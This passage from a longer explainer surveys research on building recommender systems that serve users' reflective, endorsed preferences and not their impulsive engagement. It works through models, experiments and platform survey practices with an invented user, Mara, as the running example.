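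The paper conjectures that sensible accounts are more complicated and supports this with informal arguments. Its results on simplicity assume that simplicity is measured in a reasonable programming language. The basic theorem doesn't depend on the conjecture or on this assumption, and it doesn't make the task hopeless. People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to shared normative assumptions. For example, a friend who watches Tom yawn through his ninth video assumes that yawning people are not enjoying themselves.

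Asking Tom about his goals doesn't avoid the theorem, because his answer is also behaviour. The platform still has to assume that his answers reflect his goals better than his viewing does. That assumption is reasonable, but the platform can't prove it from any log.

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe the same difficulty in practice. They argue that algorithms often "predict one thing while hoping for another". A recommender predicts clicks, although its designers hope to identify preferences. A program that automates a radiologist's work predicts the diagnoses radiologists make in the moment, although its designers want the radiologists' reflective judgements. Inversion means working back from behaviour to the mental state that produced it.

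Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a smart pantry that learns its owner's preferences from what the owner eats and uses them to restock the kitchen. The manufacturer sells it like any other appliance, so it doesn't profit from overeating. But a pantry that reorders whatever runs out fastest will keep supplying crisps to an owner who is trying to give them up. Removing the profit motive would therefore not be enough to fix a recommender that infers preferences from consumption in the same way.

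### A session with two decision-makers

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Raghavan worked out what this mistake does to a feed. In their model, the platform wants only to benefit its users but can see only how long they stay. The user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, which the paper calls system 1 and system 2, and watches a stream of items one after another. Four quantities describe what happens:

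- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time an item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. The paper calls this the content's span.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. The paper calls this moreishness, after snacks that leave people wanting another.

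The reflective self decides whether to open the app, taking into account how long the impulsive self is likely to keep the user there. After each item, the impulsive self reacts first. If the item appealed to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay.

A session therefore has two phases. The reflective self is interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v̄ − W on each. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W and brings no value. Adding the phases gives:

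Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user never opens the app and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that for Mara v̄ is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. She then wants five items per session and gains 10 units from them. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

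| Moreishness (p) | Items watched after she has had enough | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 19, if she visited | 0 | 0 |

To the platform, each increase in moreishness up to 0.9 looks like an improvement. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. For Mara that level is 10/11, or about 0.91, where sessions last 15 items. Above that level she goes "cold turkey" and quits altogether, which may explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

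The platform could also have lengthened her sessions by making better videos. If p stayed at 0 and q rose to 8/9, she would again watch nine items on average, but her net benefit would be 18 instead of 6.

One objection to the Tom example is that someone who loses by every session would stop coming. In the model he would, because his reflective self would foresee the loss. A real Tom might keep coming because he misremembers his sessions as better than they were, or because friends keep sending him links. But in the model, two users' logs can match even when both have good reason to visit, because swapping p and q leaves the pattern of session lengths unchanged. Suppose an item is worth 55 units while the reflective self is interested and costs 5 units of time. One user has a q of 0.9 and a p of 0, wants ten items on average, and gains 500. The other has a q of 0 and a p of 0.9. She comes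 for one item, perhaps a message from her sister, and stays for an average of nine more that she doesn't want. She gains 50 on the first item and loses 45 on the rest, for a net gain of 5.

### When more engagement means less benefit

Moreish content can be good for users, since videos that grip the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If v̄ rose from 3 towards 4 as p rose from 0 towards 1, Mara's net benefit would peak at about 11.5, with p around 0.55. Up to that point, longer sessions would be good for her. A platform that kept pursuing longer sessions would raise p to about 0.94, where her net benefit would again be zero.

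More generally, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove that if the content that produces the longest sessions is worse for users than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and less value per item. The second case can occur without impulsive behaviour. A Spanish course padded to thirty videos may hold Mara's considered interest for weeks because she needs to reach the end, although a good course of ten would have taught her as much.

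They also prove that engagement is a safe guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, suppose p never exceeds 0.1, every available kind of content has an average value within 0.1 of 3, and the best feed for Mara gives five-item sessions. She then loses at most about 1.3 units out of roughly 10 if her feed is chosen by session length. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely refill whenever the bowl is empty, and moreish content to potato chips.

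The model also extends to pages that offer several videos at once. A longer menu gives the reflective self better options but the impulsive self more chances to react. If each of ten thumbnails has an independent 10% chance of triggering an impulsive click, the chance that at least one does is 65%. In the paper's calculations, the menu size that maximises viewing tends to be larger than the one that is best for the user, but not always, because a longer menu can also make the reflective self choosier about staying.

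A platform can't determine which kind of content it has from session lengths alone. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan suggest asking a sample of users after their sessions how happy they are with the time they spent. If p is greater than q, benefit eventually falls as sessions get longer, and if q is greater, it eventually rises. A platform could also ask people how long they want to stay and compare their answers with how long they actually stay. Survey answers are far scarcer than clicks, but the platform needs them only to determine where it can trust clicks. This use of surveys assumes that people answer for their reflective selves.

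Changes to the app can also provide evidence. If many users leave as soon as a suggested break interrupts them, impulse was probably keeping them there. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. These inferences hold only if breaks give the reflective self a chance to act and autoplay removes that chance.

The model is theoretical and has not been fitted to any platform's data. It assumes that users' tastes are fixed and that users can accurately predict how much they will benefit from a visit. New users and people who underestimate their own impulsiveness would take longer to quit than the model predicts.

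### Enrichment and temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, turn the conflict into a rule for choosing what to recommend. Each item has an enrichment, meaning its long-term value to a particular user, and a temptation, meaning the instant gratification it offers. The user picks the available option with the highest choice score:

Choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

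The weight c lies between 0 and 1 and varies by person. A low c describes someone who usually gives in. The options always include one activity outside the platform, such as using another app or taking a walk, and this activity changes from one occasion to the next. Once the user has watched an item, it drops out of the pool.

The table gives invented values for Mara, with c at 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
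|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity clip | 1 | 10 | 7.75 |
| Celebrity interview in Spanish | 6 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Another app (outside) | 2 | 8 | 6.50 |
| Evening class (outside) | 9 | 4 | 5.25 |
| Grammar lecture | 9 | 3 | 4.50 |

A feed that ranked videos by enrichment would offer Mara the lecture. On an evening when her alternative is the other app, she would ignore the lecture, open the app and get an enrichment of 2. If the feed offered the interview, she would watch it and get 6. On the evening of her class, though, the interview would keep her at home. The lecture would then be the better recommendation, because she would turn it down and go to the class, which is worth 9.

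The platform doesn't know which evening it is, so it has to work with averages. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest value of:

P × (enrichment of the item) + (1 − P) × (average enrichment of the outside options)

P is the probability that the user chooses the item over whatever else is available. This simple form of the formula assumes that the enrichment of outside options is independent of their choice scores. The exact rule averages that enrichment over only the occasions when the user declines the item. If Mara has the class on half her evenings and the other app on the rest, the interview gives her 6 every time and the lecture averages 5.5, so the rule picks the interview.

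The paper calls this rule locally greedy because the platform plans only one round ahead. Saving items for later does not increase expected enrichment. The proof shows that the platform can take any plan that departs from the greedy order and swap or replace items to restore that order without losing expected enrichment. The result requires the platform to know everything except which outside option is available at the time.

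In this model, an extra suggestion can also harm the user, although it is commonly assumed to be harmless because the user can ignore it. If the feed shows Mara the interview and then adds the celebrity clip, she picks the clip, and her enrichment drops from 6 to 1. A platform can therefore harm users while learning their tastes, since it normally learns by showing them a wide variety of items, some of which will be tempting and worthless.

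Anwar and colleagues estimate enrichment and temptation by combining choices with ratings. They assume that a rating depends on the same two quantities but gives enrichment at least as much weight as a choice does, since people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they click on it. Suppose Mara's ratings put a weight of 0.75 on enrichment. The celebrity clip then has a rating score of 3.25 and a choice score of 7.75. Solving the two equations for these scores gives an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 10. If ratings and choices used the same weights, the equations would be identical and the ratings would add no information.

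In practice, the platform has to estimate the weights and choice scores together from many users' ratings and choices. It searches for values that predict the ratings closely and rarely give a rejected option a higher choice score than the one the user picked. The method also assumes that the choice scores of options outside the platform follow a normal distribution, and that the platform knows those options' average enrichment, perhaps from a short survey.

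### What the simulations found

Anwar and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 simulated users, 250 items and 100 outside options. After 25 warm-up rounds of random recommendations, each algorithm chose 15 items per round for 50 rounds. The method gave users more enrichment than recommendations based on clicks, ratings, pure enrichment or pure temptation, even when it had to estimate users' characteristics from data.

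Among the other algorithms, recommending by clicks or temptation surprisingly did better than recommending by ratings or enrichment when the platform's items were on average more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives. The tempting items kept users away from something worse, even though they were not especially good themselves. The paper's example is a cat video that keeps someone from gambling online. When the outside options were more enriching, tempting recommendations did harm by keeping users from them.

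The other test used MovieLens, a public collection that then held 32 million ratings of 87,500 films by about 201,000 people. It records what people rated, but not which films a recommender offered them or which they turned down. Anwar and colleagues therefore sampled users and films, took 25 ratings from each user, and used the dates of the ratings to reconstruct plausible lists of recommendations. They treated films outside the sample as the outside options. They assumed that MovieLens ratings reflect enrichment alone, reasoning that people use the site mainly to rate films, not to watch them. After estimating temptation and the choice weights, they simulated 50 rounds of viewing and repeated the whole procedure five times.

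The new rule gave more enrichment than recommendations based on ratings or clicks. The paper shows the advantage in a bar chart but does not state its size. The result is also weaker evidence than the use of real ratings suggests, because the simulated viewers chose films exactly as the model assumes and the algorithm received their estimated characteristics as known facts. Under those conditions, the theorem already gives strong reason to expect the new rule to do better. The test shows that the method can run on real ratings, but not that it would make real viewers better off.

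The model's biggest simplification may be that it gives each item one fixed enrichment value for each user. If Mara endorses a celebrity clip on a tired evening and regrets it at breakfast, the clip would need two values. Companies may also dislike a rule that sometimes works by sending users elsewhere. Anwar and colleagues suggest letting users choose at the start between a system that follows this rule and one that optimises engagement. They expect people to choose the first, because it better serves the self making the choice.

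### Judging benefit by whether people return

Ratings require extra effort from users, whereas every platform already records when people come back. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan noted that these records could help show whether content is valuable. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content has probably become more moreish and less valuable. However, their model only allows a user to keep visiting or quit.

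Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, let the frequency of visits vary. The authors, all researchers at Meta, start from the idea that people return over the long run to a platform that benefits them, while the effect of a merely gripping session soon wears off. They use a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. The rate at which a user visits at time t is:

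Visit rate = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − s)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − s))]

The sum runs over the user's earlier visits, each at some time s, and μ is the rate at which the user would visit regardless of earlier visits. The number α₁ is the average number of further visits that a session directly triggers through impulse, and α₂ is the average number it directly triggers through benefit. These averages depend on how well the session's items match two profiles of the user, one of what the user finds moreish and one of what the user finds useful. The numbers β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the two effects fade.

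The model gets around the identical-logs problem by assuming that β₁ is larger than β₂, so that the impulsive effect fades faster. In an invented example, a session of celebrity clips and a session of Spanish lessons each lead Mara to make 0.4 further visits on average. The clips act only through impulse, with a β₁ of 2 per day, and the lessons only through benefit, with a β₂ of 0.1 per day. A day later, the clips raise her visit rate by about 0.11 per day and the lessons by about 0.04. After a week, the clips add almost nothing, while the lessons still add 0.02.

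Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a platform can separate the two effects if it has enough data on visits and the items watched. It can then rank items by the profile for benefit alone. In experiments on synthetic data, the method recovered both profiles, and ranking by estimated benefit served the simulated users much better than ranking by engagement. The synthetic users behaved as the model assumes, so these experiments do not test whether impulsive effects fade faster in people.

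Habits are a reason to doubt that impulsive effects fade quickly. Someone who has opened an app every night for three years may keep doing so whatever it shows. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, in which visits may have little to do with the user's experience. If a session's impulsive effect lasted for months, the model would count it as a benefit to the user and recommend more of the content that caused it.

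In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulated users with a habitual system, which repeats what has brought rewards before, and a goal-directed one, which plans ahead. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. Under a recommender that maximised engagement, most users for whom the majority of content was addictive ended up choosing short-term rewards too often, a pattern the paper labels "addicted". Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform and did better. In this simulation, a platform that took continued use as a sign of benefit would have wrongly concluded that the first group benefited more.

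Livella and colleagues also tested a recommender with an extra component that earned rewards when users avoided content and lost them when sessions ran long. It reduced addictive patterns, although in the simpler version many users eventually left. Training both components on every interaction made moderate use more stable. The designers decide in advance that long sessions are harmful instead of inferring benefit from the logs, and that assumption would be wrong for someone like Ines.

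Visits can also fall because a recommender has worked. If Mara learns enough Spanish to talk to her neighbour, she may stop opening the app for lessons. A model that infers benefit from return visits would then lower its estimate of how much the lessons helped her. The platform cannot tell from the timing of her visits whether she left satisfied or disappointed, so it would have to ask her.

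## Learning endorsed goals from ratings and surveys

A platform can ask users what they would ideally like to see, or whether a video was worth their time, but it will get answers from few people about few items. It can still use these answers to rank everything by training a model to predict them from what it already knows about each user and item. The model can then predict answers for everyone else, including people who never saw the question. This is the same kind of task as predicting a like or a share, and the predicted answer can be another term in the value formula.

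The practice is common. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which were already using such surveys. Surveys have one clear advantage over clicks: the platform can choose at random whom to ask. Likes and comments come mostly from a small minority of users, and people can game them.

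The predictions are weak, however. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain roughly 4% of the variation in answers. They are a poor guide to whether a particular user will value a particular video, but they may still improve a feed on average over many rankings.

Workshop participants had also often gotten very different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Several said it was hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, since being worth someone's time is a low bar. That may be why YouTube once used a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

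### An experiment with actual and ideal preferences

Few surveys ask directly about the conflict between what people want and what they wish they wanted. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) did so by measuring how much people say they would ideally want an item (their ideal preferences) separately from how much they actually want it. They then tested recommendations based on the answers.

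In the training study, 898 people saw 52 social media posts of news articles. They rated on 100-point scales how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later, and then how much they actually and ideally wanted to read it. The researchers set aside ten articles as possible recommendations, chosen for the size of the gap between actual and ideal ratings. For each of the ten, they trained one model to predict the actual rating and another to predict the ideal rating, using only people's "read now" and "save for later" answers about the other 42 articles. The models were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of tests, such as whether they rated a certain article above 60.

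The researchers tested the models on people whose data was not used in training. Predictions were off by about 25 points on average, a large error on a 100-point scale. But the article a model ranked first was among the person's actual top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% by chance. Personalisation helped less with ideal preferences than with actual ones. The model's choice scored 6.6 points higher on actual preference than the single article with the highest average rating, but only 3.2 points higher on ideal preference. Perhaps people's ideals differ less from person to person than their actual preferences do, or perhaps "read now" and "save for later" ratings reveal less about ideals.

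The preregistered main experiment had 6,488 new participants. They gave "read now" and "save for later" ratings for the 42 articles but were not asked about their ideals. The software then recommended one of the ten remaining articles. Depending on the group, it chose the article it predicted the person would actually most want to read, the one it predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. Both kinds of personalised recommendation beat the random ones on every measure.

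The two models picked the same article for many people, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 participants for whom the models picked different articles. After rating the recommendation, these participants chose between reading it and reading an article picked at random from the ten. Whatever they chose, everyone then read the recommended article and answered more questions. The table gives the results, on seven-point scales except in the first and last rows.

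| Measure | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
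| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and ten of the eleven preregistered predictions held. The exception was that people who read the actual-preference article were no more likely to say they would read similar ones in future.

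### What one recommended article can show

The experiment gives good evidence that the two kinds of preference differ in a way that software can learn, and that people judge the resulting recommendations differently. Random assignment rules out the explanation that more reflective people sought out worthier articles. Since the participants had not discussed their ideals beforehand, they probably weren't just trying to match their earlier answers.

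The drawbacks are larger than the 12-point drop in readership suggests. Of the people who received an ideal-preference recommendation, 60% preferred a random article. They had to read the recommendation anyway in the experiment, but on a real platform they would have scrolled past it. Khambatta and colleagues found that none of the significant effects differed between people who had chosen the recommended article and people who had not. So the article seems to have been worth reading even for those who declined it, but a feed can't provide that benefit to people who scroll past.

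The choice of articles also favoured the ideal condition. Among the people in the training study whose two recommendations would have differed, the ideal-preference article scored about 15 points higher on ideal preference and only about 4 points lower on actual preference. A platform with millions of videos can find something far more tempting than the best of ten news articles, so switching to ideal-preference recommendations might reduce its engagement much more.

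The other weakness is the reliance on self-reports. The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal. Readers may say that finance tips made them better off because such tips are meant to do that. Nobody checked whether they saved any money, or whether those who said they would use the service again did so. Even the better scores were modest, since 3.91 for feeling better off is just under the midpoint of the scale.

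Reading a single article also can't show whether people would tire of a feed full of ideal-preference articles or come to like it. There is one hint that they might come to like it. Among people who had turned down their recommendation but had to read it anyway, those who got an ideal-preference article were somewhat more willing to read similar ones later. The researchers had not predicted this, and the statistical evidence that the effect was different for willing readers was borderline.

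### Longer trials with podcasts

In an earlier four-week field study, *How Intention Informed Recommendations Modulate Choices* (2019), Yang, Sobolev and colleagues gave 105 college students a podcast app. During sign-up, the students picked topics they wanted to hear about and, optionally, narrower subtopics they aspired to hear about. Half then saw channels ranked by popularity. The other half saw the same channels ranked by a score that gave one point for each of the channel's topics the student had picked, plus another point if the student had picked its main topic. If the invented user Mara had picked "Education" and "Language Courses", a Spanish course that listed both, one of them as its main topic, would have scored three, and a celebrity talk show under "TV & Film" would have scored zero.

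The second list raised the share of subscriptions that matched the chosen topics by 72% at sign-up. Over the following weeks, the increase was 36.5% for subscriptions and about 25% for listening time. The effect was smaller for listening than for subscribing, as one would expect if people did not follow through on some subscriptions, but much of it remained. A company that tracked only total subscriptions and total listening time would have missed the difference.

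Yang and colleagues also varied the app's home page. For half the students, it included episodes from unfamiliar channels, which collaborative filtering picked based on the students' subscriptions. This raised satisfaction among students who had signed up with the topic-based list and lowered it among those who had used the popularity list. A plausible reason is that collaborative filtering builds on a student's existing subscriptions, even when they came from the popularity list. The study was small, though, and it compared the topic-based list with a popularity list, not with a feed that had learned each student's habits.

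In *Choice of Implicit Signal Matters* (2022), Nazari and colleagues at Spotify found a similar contrast without asking users any questions. They deployed two podcast recommenders, one trained to predict what people would play and the other to predict what they would subscribe to, and the two led people to listen to substantially different podcasts. Training on plays favoured some categories of podcast over others and could undermine what the researchers called users' aspirational interests. As a remedy, they tested calibration, which adjusts a list so that its mix of categories matches a target mix. They concluded that a balanced list could serve users' aspirational interests as well as those reflected in their plays.

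Subscriptions are attractive evidence of users' endorsed goals because subscribing takes more thought than playing something, and platforms already record it. But like other behaviour, subscriptions can be ambiguous. Mara might subscribe to a Spanish podcast because she endorses learning the language or because the sign-up page listed it first.

Trials of several months are feasible even without a platform's cooperation. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to re-rank people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. It recruited from July to September 2024, and 9,386 people kept the extension for at least a week. Of these, 5,294 still had it on January 10, 2025. The trial aimed to reduce polarisation, so it doesn't test ideal preferences, but a similar extension could show Khambatta's two kinds of recommendation for months and record whether people kept it installed.

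### Ranking tweets by stated preference

Political posts raise a different problem, because people may say they want posts simply because they agree with them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

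Readers rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger and more hostility towards readers' political opponents, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents. The chronological feed came from accounts the same person followed, so the choice of accounts can't fully explain these differences.

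Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the person answered "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The new feed was happier than Twitter's selection and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile.

The political improvement was less impressive on closer inspection. The feed became less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political out-group, the side the reader opposes. Hostility fell because the feed showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new feed also didn't differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made readers feel about either side.

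Reflection did not weaken such loyalties here, though Lerman's argument might suggest it would. Milli and colleagues point to earlier work on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference did reduce exposure to people's own racial or religious group, and suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate. If so, better measurement of what people endorse won't remove it, and a designer who wants people to hear from opponents needs a separate reason for showing their posts. In one version of the simulation, the researchers broke ties between equally scored tweets in favour of those without hostility instead of at random. This greatly reduced attacks on the out-group and avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side.

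The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. People might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if the pool had contained more of them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults' news feeds, offers some support for this. Its participants curated feeds that resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did, yet contained a similar amount of content from across the political divide. But 30% of the people interviewed were political independents, who have less reason to avoid either side.

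The simulation also used people's real answers about every tweet. A working platform would have to predict those answers, and prediction errors could weaken the effect or add new biases.

### Survey models on large platforms

YouTube has used survey predictions for years. In a 2021 account of YouTube's recommender, the executive Cristos Goodrow described staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a new language. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. It trains a model on the answers to predict ratings for everyone, and checks the model's accuracy against answers held back from training. The Mozilla Foundation has argued that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. Goodrow doesn't say how much weight YouTube gives predicted ratings compared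 with clicks and viewing time, so his account doesn't settle the matter.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Engineers reduce the answers to two categories and train a small model on them. The model's inputs are the predictions that the main ranking system already makes, such as the chance of a like, and other facts about the user and the video, so it can learn which patterns of predicted behaviour go with real interest. Its output enters the final value formula, which gives videos with high predicted interest a modest boost and moves those with low predicted interest down.

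When Meta's earlier rule of thumb labelled a video as a match for a user's interests, it was right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. The new model also found 66.1% of the true matches, up from 45.4%. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. So asking people what interests them need not reduce engagement. But Mara could truthfully answer that a celebrity clip matches her interests very well. Meta's model estimates her tastes more accurately, but it doesn't identify which of them she wants to guide her viewing.

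Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of views and gets a response to fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, or less than one answer per 10,000 views. In ordinary training, the behavioural data would outweigh these answers, so they trained a small, separate part of the model on survey answers alone. They also added a training step that shifts the main ranking so that videos that satisfied people rank above those that did not. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in each.

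Because so few people reply, those who do may differ from those who don't. Meta weights the responses to correct for this, but weighting can adjust only for differences that the company records, such as age or frequency of use. If people in a good mood are more likely to answer, for example, weighting can't correct for that.

The timing of the question also matters. Kuaishou's question appears while the video is still playing, once the viewer has watched seven seconds or half of it, and the company says it wants to measure people's immediate experience. To check the question's validity, Li and colleagues showed that viewers who answered "satisfied" also engaged more than usual with the video, so people were not tapping at random. But this test would be a poor way to choose questions, because a question that revealed viewers' regret about gripping videos would fail it.

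A comparison of three survey questions at Meta shows how this could happen. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports on roughly 60,000 to 76,000 answers to each question. One asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time, another whether it matched their interests, and the third how likely they were to return to the platform for more like it. The researchers added each answer to a model that predicted whether the person would come back the next day. The question about returning raised the model's accuracy from 78% to 83%. The other two made no significant difference.

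Of the three questions, "worth your time" comes closest to asking about endorsement, but a company that chose its question by this test would drop it. When Meta used the question about returning in a live ranking system, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6% in a 14-day test. This is a useful product improvement, but Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish longer-term value to users.

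Their data also suggest that people intend to return for different reasons. For videos about learning, motivation and do-it-yourself projects, intention to return correlated more strongly with whether the video was worth the viewer's time (0.69) than with whether it matched their interests (0.55). For videos about celebrities, fashion and technology, the correlation with matching interests was stronger (0.65 versus 0.51). If Mara plans to come back for both the clip and the lesson, a model of her intention to return would treat them alike.

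The company tests described here mostly measure survey answers, engagement and return visits. Improvements in people's lives are much harder to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. These results don't support promises of large benefits, though they don't rule out an effect on well-being either, because the experiments can't capture changes in what publishers produce.

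### Combining several kinds of evidence

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats the preferences people express directly through controls and settings as the most robust evidence for platforms to use. Where those are missing, a platform can use the accounts people choose to follow, or survey a sample of users and predict everyone else's answers. The institute also suggests that small groups of users deliberate at length about what the recommender should aim for. As a check, outside researchers can survey people about regret and loss of self-control.

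This order is sensible because it starts with what people have deliberately said about themselves. But there is little data at the top of the list, since most platforms at the 2024 workshop reported that only a few percent of users touch any ranking control apart from following accounts. Follows also depend partly on the algorithm because, as Milli and colleagues note, people tend to follow accounts that it has already shown them.

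A January 2026 proposal tries to make up for the faults of each source by combining them. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), which the research organisation calls a rough research note, describes a recommender that aims for feeds people would still be glad to have viewed weeks later. It would learn from three main sources:

- ratings that users give a few days after viewing
- what users are naturally drawn to
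- occasional interviews that prompt more reflective answers

It would also track which items led to things the user found worthwhile, and when the user would rather have taken a walk or a nap.

Suppose Mara watches a celebrity clip to the end, which the system counts in the clip's favour. Three days later she can't remember anything about it and gives it a low rating, so the system lowers its estimate. It then offers her grammar lectures, which she rates highly because she feels she ought to. She abandons each one after a minute, and the system uses this behaviour to correct for her ratings. In an interview, she explains that she wants to talk to her neighbour from Peru and finds grammar tables useless. The system can then look for conversations in Spanish, which her ratings and viewing had not clearly pointed to.

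Delayed ratings have their own errors. People forget, and days later they may see no lasting value in a joke they liked, even if it was exactly what they needed at the time. Interviews, like other ways of questioning people, may partly create the preferences they record. Forethought acknowledges that people may struggle to know what they want or to judge afterwards what was useful.

It also describes a chicken-and-egg problem, since a good system needs plenty of data about long-term preferences, but users will supply that data only to a system that is already good. It proposes interviewing a few people in depth and using the results to train models that predict endorsement from more plentiful data. It suggests starting with people who are unhappy enough with their social media use to tolerate a clumsy early version. This is practical, but people who want to change their habits may differ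 from everyone else, so a model trained on them could overestimate how much other users want their feeds to change.

### Adding endorsement to Mara's score

However a platform obtains the prediction, it has to decide how much the prediction counts. In the invented example, the celebrity clip scored 2.45 and the Spanish lesson 1.01. Suppose a survey model now predicts a probability of 0.2 that Mara would endorse having watched the clip, and 0.9 for the lesson. With a weight of w on this term, the lesson ranks first when:

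1.01 + 0.9w > 2.45 + 0.2w

The difference in endorsement is 0.7 and the old gap is 1.44, so w has to exceed 1.44 / 0.7, or about 2.06.

| Weight on endorsement | Celebrity clip | Spanish lesson | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.45 | 1.01 | Clip |
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.91 | Clip |
| 2 | 2.85 | 2.81 | Clip |
| 3 | 3.05 | 3.71 | Lesson |

At a weight of 2.06, endorsement supplies about 1.85 of the lesson's 2.86 points. A share has a much higher weight, 10, but shares are rare. The 2.06 threshold depends on the platform's other weights and would double if they all doubled.

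The threshold rises when a model predicts answers poorly, because a model fitted to keep its errors small will then make predictions close to the average. With a correlation of 0.2, the predictions spread only about a fifth as widely as the real answers. If Mara's gap of 0.7 shrank in the same proportion, to 0.14, the lesson would need a weight above 10. A platform that adds a survey term with a cautious weight may therefore change very little, even if users' real answers differ sharply.

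A high enough weight causes the opposite problem. If Mara's app has 50 lessons like this lesson and 50 clips like this clip, a weight of 3 ranks all the lessons above all the clips. She wanted to spend only part of her evening on Spanish. Calibration, which the Spotify researchers used for podcasts, fits her wishes better because it can reserve a share of the feed for lessons and fill the rest as usual.

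### Who should set the weight

Companies currently set such weights, usually with retention in mind. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms have no agreed way to find the weights that maximise long-term retention, since experiments can cover only a small part of the possible combinations. Even if a company found that return visits peak at an endorsement weight of 1, at which Mara still gets the clip first, that would not show that 1 is the right weight for her.

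Mara has the best claim to decide because the goal is hers, but it makes little sense to ask her to choose between 2 and 2.06. Khambatta and colleagues suggest letting people set how often the algorithm shows them particular kinds of content, such as more about retirement savings and less celebrity gossip. Mara could ask for Spanish in a third of her feed and let the software work out the ranking.

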